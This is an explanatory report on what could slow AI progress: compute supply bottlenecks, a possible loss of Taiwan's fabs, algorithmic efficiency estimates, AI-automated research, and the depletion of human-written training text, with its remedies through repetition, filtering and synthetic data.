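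The assumed construction times still looked accurate in 2026, when memory makers and TSMC were short of capacity and much of the new supply was not due until 2028 or later. But the assumed growth rate has proved inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If spending triples every year, the simple extrapolation reaches a trillion dollars around 2029.

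Investors could also judge demand sooner than the argument assumed. They didn't have to wait for the next cluster, because sales of existing products were already growing quickly: Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Developers also avoided the wait to build by renting compute that others had already built. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of its second. This works only while other companies have chips to rent out. Once the leading developers use most of the world's supply, they will have to wait for new fabs.

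Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. But at OpenAI, the share of compute used for research and training fell from 2024 to about half in 2025, because serving customers took more.

### Limits on chips and on single runs

Even with plenty of fabs, compute per chip improves at a limited pace. Some of the improvement comes from putting more silicon and memory into each chip, which uses more of the scarce parts. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times as large as the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. If silicon output stopped growing, compute production could grow only as fast as speed per unit of silicon. The commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that this speed grows 1.35-fold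 a year, which gives a tenfold increase in about eight years.

Progress in chips and algorithms also limits how long a training run is worth continuing, since a later start gets better ones. If a developer cannot upgrade a run midway, the best length for a given finishing date is:

**best length in years = 1 ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)**

Genewein and colleagues assume growth rates that multiply to 11.25, which makes the best length for a training run five months. If spending stopped growing, the product would fall to 4.5 and the best length would rise to eight months. If chips also stopped improving, it would rise to eleven months. Developers could therefore make up some of the compute lost in a stall by training for longer, but this would multiply their compute by only about 1.6 to 2.2, and only once.

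Latency also limits very large training runs. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can share the arithmetic, but they still need time to exchange results. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that each matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds to start and run on an Nvidia A100, plus 9.2 microseconds to share the result between the chips in a server. A layer needs four multiplications on the way forward and the equivalent of four on the way back, so each batch spends at least 8 × 13.7, or about 110, microseconds in every layer.

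Rounding that up to 120 microseconds, Epoch AI calculated that the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and need about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. With 60 million tokens (words or parts of words) per batch, training would take about 230 million batches, at a tenth of a second each. Communication between servers is slower, so Epoch AI's final estimate of the limit is between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. That is 6,000 to 200,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a level that would take five to eight more years to reach if compute grew fivefold each year. Engineers could raise the limit with larger servers, more direct connections, bigger batches or models with fewer layers.

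### If Taiwan's supply stopped

A war or blockade that shut TSMC's plants in Taiwan would produce a compute wall faster than anything else in this section. TSMC packages the chips as well as making the logic dies, so the only chips that could still ship would be those that had already left its packaging lines, about eight weeks of output. The plants now under construction would reduce the danger only slowly, because TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad.

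Other manufacturers make about 10% of advanced wafers, close to the 12% that the four big designers used in 2025, so AI companies could in principle replace much of their lost logic supply by outbidding everyone else. But they would have to redesign their chips for different factories and find another source of packaging, where TSMC has far fewer substitutes. Memory, buildings and power supplies would pile up in the meantime, creating an overhang.

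Existing chips would keep running, and the leading developers could still buy or rent a larger share of them. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If it could obtain half, its compute would grow three- to fivefold, about as much as in a normal year. After that, its progress would depend almost entirely on better algorithms. Chinese developers, whom export controls already restrict, would lose less if China's own fabs kept working.

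### How long each limit would hold

| Limit | When it binds | How long it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | since 2024 | easing, with a gap of about 10% at the end of 2026 |
| Memory | since 2025 | until 2028, or 2030 on SK Hynix's forecast |
| Leading-edge wafers | 2026 | at least until new fabs open in 2027 and 2028 |
| Loss of Taiwan's fabs | within months | about 2 years to upgrade fabs elsewhere, 4–5 to build new ones |
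| Useful run length | around 2027 | as long as chips and algorithms keep improving |
| Latency | 2030s | until engineers redesign networks or models |

A blockade that left the fabs intact could end sooner than the table suggests.

The memory shortage could last for years but delay the growth of compute by only months. In 2025 the HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, while the total computing power of new chips grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar of memory supported about 1.4 times as much compute. Epoch AI cites one analyst's forecast that HBM output will grow 45% a year to 2028. If both rates hold, yearly additions of compute would double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold. The world's stock would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 200 million at the end of 2028, roughly half a year later than it would have with 2.5-fold growth.

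## Can better algorithms make up for missing compute?

A developer that can't get more chips or electricity can still look for algorithms that do more with the compute it has. By a common estimate, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. If that continued through a five-year shortage, the same chips would do the work of 243 times as many by the end.

A shortage of compute could slow progress in algorithms too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in very large training runs. But AI systems have begun to do some of this research, and they might speed it up even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

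### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much AI has improved, work out how much of that came from extra training compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. That remainder includes every gain that didn't come from compute, such as gains from better training data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score and fitted a simple formula to it:

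**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

1. To estimate k, they used families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and varied the compute. The average k was 0.168.
2. With k fixed, they calculated b for each leading model. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year.

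The result depends heavily on k, because if compute helps less, algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The yearly gain is 4-fold using the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 family, and the full uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of threefold a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* and covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) included some later training and got 3.5-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a rough best guess of tenfold for all stages of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute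 needed to match an existing model falls. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, at the low end, holds model size and data fixed.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | fixed model size and data |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (2–40×) | mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1–50×) | mostly pretraining |
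| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | all training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | catching up with existing models |

The catch-up figures are a poor guide to how much a leader could improve if it can't get more compute, because a follower can copy methods or train on a stronger model's output, while the leader has nobody to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold rise in compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that developers share. It also finds that some models need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. In a stall, developers with inefficient methods would therefore have much more room to improve than the leader.

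### If research runs on compute

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Whitfill and colleagues derived how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. They use logarithmic growth rates, so fourfold growth counts as ln 4.

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, so Y = F(AC), where A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F is some function.
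2. Suppose F is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Then growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C). They estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that a doubling lengthens the horizon by 37%.
3. Algorithms improve faster with more experimental compute E, but ideas get harder to find. The standard economic formula for this is dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.
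4. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. It can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
5. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Everything that multiplies g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches METR's original trend. If spending froze and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, each doubling would take about 28 months.

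If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1 and efficiency was tripling each year before the freeze, it would afterwards rise by the same absolute amount each year. After five years it would be 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but barely in method. If the power law holds, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families. The lines flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained its small and large models on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

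The fit is good, but it rests on two families and 30 data points, and most of the horizons are inferred from other tests. A curve that flattens at larger scale fits even better, at 0.972. If the flattening is real, slower compute growth would delay reaching a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the formula hardly changes the main result, and halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

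The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown.

METR's newer measurements suggest an earlier arrival than both dates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the time horizon METR measures doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is just under four more doublings. AI would get there in 2027 at the faster pace or 2028 at the slower one, so it may pass this milestone before the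 slowdown starts. The latest measurements are less reliable, however. METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices of method.

The faster doubling is also a problem for the theory. With the constants above, a doubling every 131 days requires compute to grow almost ninefold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew no more than about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Ho and colleagues date a similar speed-up to spring 2024 and link it to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Horizon growth may therefore follow compute growth over many years but outpace it for a time when a new technique arrives.

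### Gains that appear only at large scale

The derivation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

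They explain most of the gap with two changes that save more compute as training runs grow. The larger change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes a larger run. The other change was the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

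Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of training text cut it by 3.7, and everything else cut it by 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

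If they are right, part of the measured past growth in algorithmic efficiency came from growth in compute. Suppose a company trains larger and larger models without changing its algorithm. The algorithm's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind as the models grow, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The extrapolation is bold, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the runs of 2023 used roughly 100,000 times as much compute. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and better data. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if better algorithms help only at larger scale.

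Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a toy model to show what an extreme form of this dependence would mean. They write T for training compute and C for capability:

**C = min(A, T) × T**

An algorithm helps only up to the point where the developer has enough compute to use it.

| | Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
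| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| More compute only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the second row, a tenfold better algorithm does not raise capability while compute is stuck at 10. But the algorithm remains available as an overhang, so when compute later rises to 100, capability jumps 100-fold instead of tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute. A long shortage would give them a reason to look for such methods, as university researchers already do.

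Some evidence supports the reply. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, even though the target did not grow. Gundlach's figure of 1.6-fold a year at fixed size is lower but still represents substantial progress. The toy model is therefore too pessimistic for a long stall. It could be more accurate for a short one, because research teams need time to change direction.

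### If AI does the research

Better AI can speed up research, which leads to better algorithms and then to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires:

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1**

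Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown roughly threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5 if one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index counts as one unit of capability, which means each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

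The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers almost no help at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so the loop falls short of the threshold.

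The margin is small. If research productivity doubled over just the latest five of those points, the recent rate would be 15%, which is the threshold. The threshold also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already exceeds it. If only Gundlach's 1.6-fold a year would continue without more compute, the threshold rises to about 36%.

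Tadepalli finds similar uncertainty with a different model. For AI to replace human researchers, it has to handle more kinds of research task and use less inference compute on each one. Progress on one can't replace progress on the other. Humans remain the bottleneck if AI learns no new tasks, however little compute it uses. As it does learn new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work unless each task takes less compute.

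Each requirement has a score that must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both scores exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether AI researchers would get past a compute wall.

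### Would a lack of experiments hold AI researchers back?

Millions of AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. How much they could achieve depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers alone add nothing. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers would only double research output. If the elasticity is above 1, adding researchers can increase output without limit.

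In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their results ranged from the two being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other, and Cunningham and colleagues call them inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do. If they do, a compute wall would at least stop experiments from needing more and more compute, because the largest models would stop growing.

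Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI researchers could get around much of the shortage, for example by choosing experiments more carefully and running them at smaller scale. Ho is more skeptical in Epoch AI's newsletter. He cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and has described many ideas that worked in small tests but failed in large ones. Ho also doubts that very powerful methods needing little compute are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already.

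The NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some direct evidence. METR found that AI agents discovered cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agents to pickers who quickly strip the lower branches and can't reach the rest. Human contributors kept finding gains, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. One of their more fundamental contributions, a training method called Muon, cut training time by 21%.

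Coordination could be another limit. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers would have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI companies report that their models already do a lot of research work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Anthropic says humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

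Outside tests have found a gap between AI agents' ability to carry out research and their ability to decide what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

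The agents did all the engineering without help, but the study's researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have lowered the scores, and two projects are a small sample.

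Agents with budget to spare were limited by poor judgement, not by compute. Their judgement would have to improve before AI could make up for a shortage of chips.

The developers' own benchmarks give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. They caution that benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up when training a real language model.

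AI companies have since replaced the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research, but these tests had not shown it replacing the people who direct that research.

### When a compute wall would also stop algorithms

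If compute stayed completely flat for five years, the assumptions discussed above would lead to very different gains in efficiency.

| Assumption | Gain after five years |
|---|---|
| AI research becomes self-sustaining | more than 243× |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute | 243× |
| Only gains at fixed size continue, at 1.6-fold a year | about 10× |
| Experimental compute drives research, and β is 1 | 6.5× |
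| New algorithms help only in larger runs | none until compute grows |

Progress stops completely only under the last assumption, and the steady gains on small models are evidence against it. The assumptions in the two rows above fit the evidence better. Under those, a hard compute wall would slow algorithmic progress severely, and five years would yield roughly as much as two years do now.

Even if algorithms kept improving at their old pace, they would not fully make up for the missing compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, algorithms supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, they supply about 60%. To replace all the missing compute, algorithms would have to improve faster just as experiments became scarce, and only automated AI researchers could plausibly make that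 happen.

The effect also depends on which kind of compute runs short. A shortage of chips or memory limits both experiments and large training runs. If the limit applies only to single runs, for example because one site has limited power, developers can still run more experiments elsewhere. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, freezing training compute while experimental compute keeps growing removes only about half of the growth in the time horizon.

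## Running out of human text

A developer with enough chips and electricity can still run short of text. Pretraining the largest models takes so much that developers may soon use up most of the high-quality text on the public web. How much that would slow them depends on how much more training they can get from the text they have and whether models can write useful new training text.

### Why a larger model needs more text

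In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law. It predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D:

**error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains each term. E is the unpredictability of language, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the error from a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the third is the error from too little text. Making the model larger shrinks only the second term, so without more text the benefit fades.

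Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The Chinchilla researchers found that a given budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens for each parameter, so the ideal amount of text is:

**tokens = √(20 × training compute ÷ 6)**

For Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ideal amount of text is about 41 trillion tokens, or roughly 33 trillion English words. A hundred times as much compute would need ten times as much text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the ideal amount of text grows about 2.2-fold each year.

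### How much text there is

The stock of text grows far more slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates it at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, growing by 0 to 10% a year. The estimate multiplies the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of text per page, converts the result to tokens at roughly four bytes each, and allows for the uncertainty in each number.

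They judged that only 10 to 40% of web text would be useful for training after removing duplicates, but that models could train on it several times. With both adjustments, the stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach this limit around 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers trained smaller models on more text so that the models were cheaper to run, they would reach the limit about a year sooner.

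Training sets kept up with this trend at first. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, used just over 32 trillion, according to ForkLog. This smaller figure is only weak evidence that text is running out, because DeepSeek's run used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and did not need more text. The leading American companies rarely publish such figures.

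Still, 40 trillion tokens is not far below 51 trillion, the low end of what Villalobos and colleagues considered usable (10% of 510 trillion). Some developers may have little good web text left that they haven't already used for training.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest response is to repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to see how well this works. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 178 billion tokens once, and an identical model read 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's error was only 0.5% higher. They summed up their results in a formula:

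**effective text = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))**

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. At that value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Later studies give lower estimates. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same formula to their own models and got an R\* of 4.4, which limits the gain to 5.4 times. R\* rose to 6.9 when they kept half of each model's connections switched off and varied which half during training.

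The formula also leaves out the harm that repetition can do. A model trained on the same text too many times memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the size of the model relative to its text (N/U). In one test with 500 million tokens, the older formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted text better.

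Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. Repeated text fell to half the value of new text, on average, after four or five passes when training used 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it used 300. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Their fitted law predicts that, past a certain point, any extra compute makes the model worse, whether it is spent on a larger model or more passes.

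That would make a fixed stock of text a limit, but developers can change how they train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimated how good a model could become from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models did better again when the researchers strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its normal level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the two changes together would match the usual method trained on 5.17 times as much text. Running several models takes more compute than running one, but a single small model trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the benefit.

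Hiding part of the text also helps. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly masked some of the input during training, which helped as much as having 1.3 times the text (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*). Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order (*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*). One overtook an ordinary model after about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, which developers can also do with ordinary models.

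### Looser filters, pictures and private text

Developers could get more text by relaxing their filters, which discard most of the web before training. The open dataset DCLM keeps only 2.4% of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 6.7 trillion. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on unfiltered text once performed better than models trained on strictly filtered text 32 times. The researchers expect a moderate filter with fewer repeats to work better than either. Computer code can also supplement the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks that involve only ordinary language.

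Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Together with the indexed web's text, that makes about 4.2 times as much data as the text alone. But images and video may be harder to learn from. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, because there are only tens of thousands, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.

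Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on all of this text would delay running out of human text by about a year and a half. They doubt that any developer could use it all, because doing so would seriously violate users' privacy and several rival companies control the data. Much of the text is also of poor quality.

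Paying people to write is possible but slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, several times OpenAI's 2026 compute budget. Paid writing makes more sense for narrow subjects, where a small amount of expert text can be valuable.

### Why sparse models could run out sooner

The forecast for 2028 assumed that models use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token through only a few parts of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that such models need more text for the same compute.

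1. The compute needed to process a token depends on the active parameters, so a sparse model can read more tokens on the same budget.
2. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that the best model for a given budget has more parameters in total as sparsity rises, but fewer active ones. It therefore trains on more text.
3. From their measurements, Nesov estimates that a model with one-eighth of its parameters active needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary one. With one thirty-second active, it needs about 6 times as many.
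4. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for the ordinary kind of model at the scale of Llama 3. Six times that is 240.

At 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens, which is the entire adjusted stock. The text runs out at about a twelfth of the compute Villalobos and colleagues expected, or a year and a half earlier if compute grows fivefold a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests that a developer might train on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but doubts this would work well.

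Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, may also gain less from repetition. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, small ordinary models could train on the same text eight times with little harm, but mixture-of-experts models began to suffer at four passes and fell behind the ordinary ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, including the inactive ones. Strong dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, or strong masking, which randomly hides parts of the text, restored the sparse models' lead even beyond 64 passes, though nothing fully matched new text. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports milder effects. Sparse models kept their lead when they reused data, though models with 7 billion parameters got worse after more than two passes.

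A developer short of text could also build a less sparse model and accept some loss of efficiency. So Nesov's argument makes an earlier slowdown likely but does not show that progress would stop.

### Do small experiments carry over?

The largest comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues used 178 billion different tokens, about a two-hundredth of the number in Qwen 3's training set. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suspects that very large training sets already repeat the same ideas in different words. For example, a model that has understood ten explanations of the Schrödinger equation learns little physics from ten more. If the commenter is right, training on such a set several times would help less than the small experiments suggest.

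Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how training on a text and on its translation would change a model's parameters. The two changes had little in common in weak models but became similar in more capable ones, for which a translation works more like a repeat. They also measured how closely 192 million web documents resembled one another. Close matches in meaning became more common at a predictable rate up to about a million documents, but increased much faster beyond 10 million. When they trained models on limited pools of documents, this did little harm to the smallest models but increasingly harmed larger ones. A developer who tests a training set on small models could therefore overestimate how long it will remain useful.

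Another commenter argues that new text keeps helping even when it seems repetitive, because much of what text describes is rare and a model may need to see something many times before it learns it. If a subject comes up once in a trillion tokens, only a training set of many trillions will contain enough examples of it. This supports collecting more text, but not training repeatedly on the same text, which adds no new examples of rare subjects.

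### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But it is hard to produce text that the next model can learn anything from.

Careless use of model-written text can make the next model worse. Shumailov and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* paper that when each generation of models learns from the output of the last, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Researchers call this model collapse. To see how it starts, suppose a model mentions some rare subject in one document out of 10,000, and a developer collects 10,000 of its documents to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject (0.9999^10,000). In that case the next model never learns about it, and neither does any later model trained only on its output. Each model's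 mistakes also enter the next model's training text.

Keeping human text in the mix counters this because it brings rare subjects back in every generation. Filtering can remove the mistakes, and it works best in fields where an automatic verifier can run a program or check a proof. The check then adds information the first model lacked. Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data was most promising in such fields and were less sure about ordinary language.

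*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of synthetic pretraining data cited here. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and made synthetic text in two ways. In rephrasing, a model rewrote web pages as clear, encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers. In the textbook method, a model wrote new chapters on subjects drawn from web keywords.

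| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | no better |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | same error 5 to 10 times faster, with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | notably worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | better after about 20 billion tokens |

Models trained on rephrased text showed no sign of collapse. Mixtures with textbook-style text did show the pattern expected from collapse, although the study covered only one round of training on generated text. Surprisingly, generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't write better training text. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from putting human knowledge into a more useful form, and little from the generator's own knowledge.

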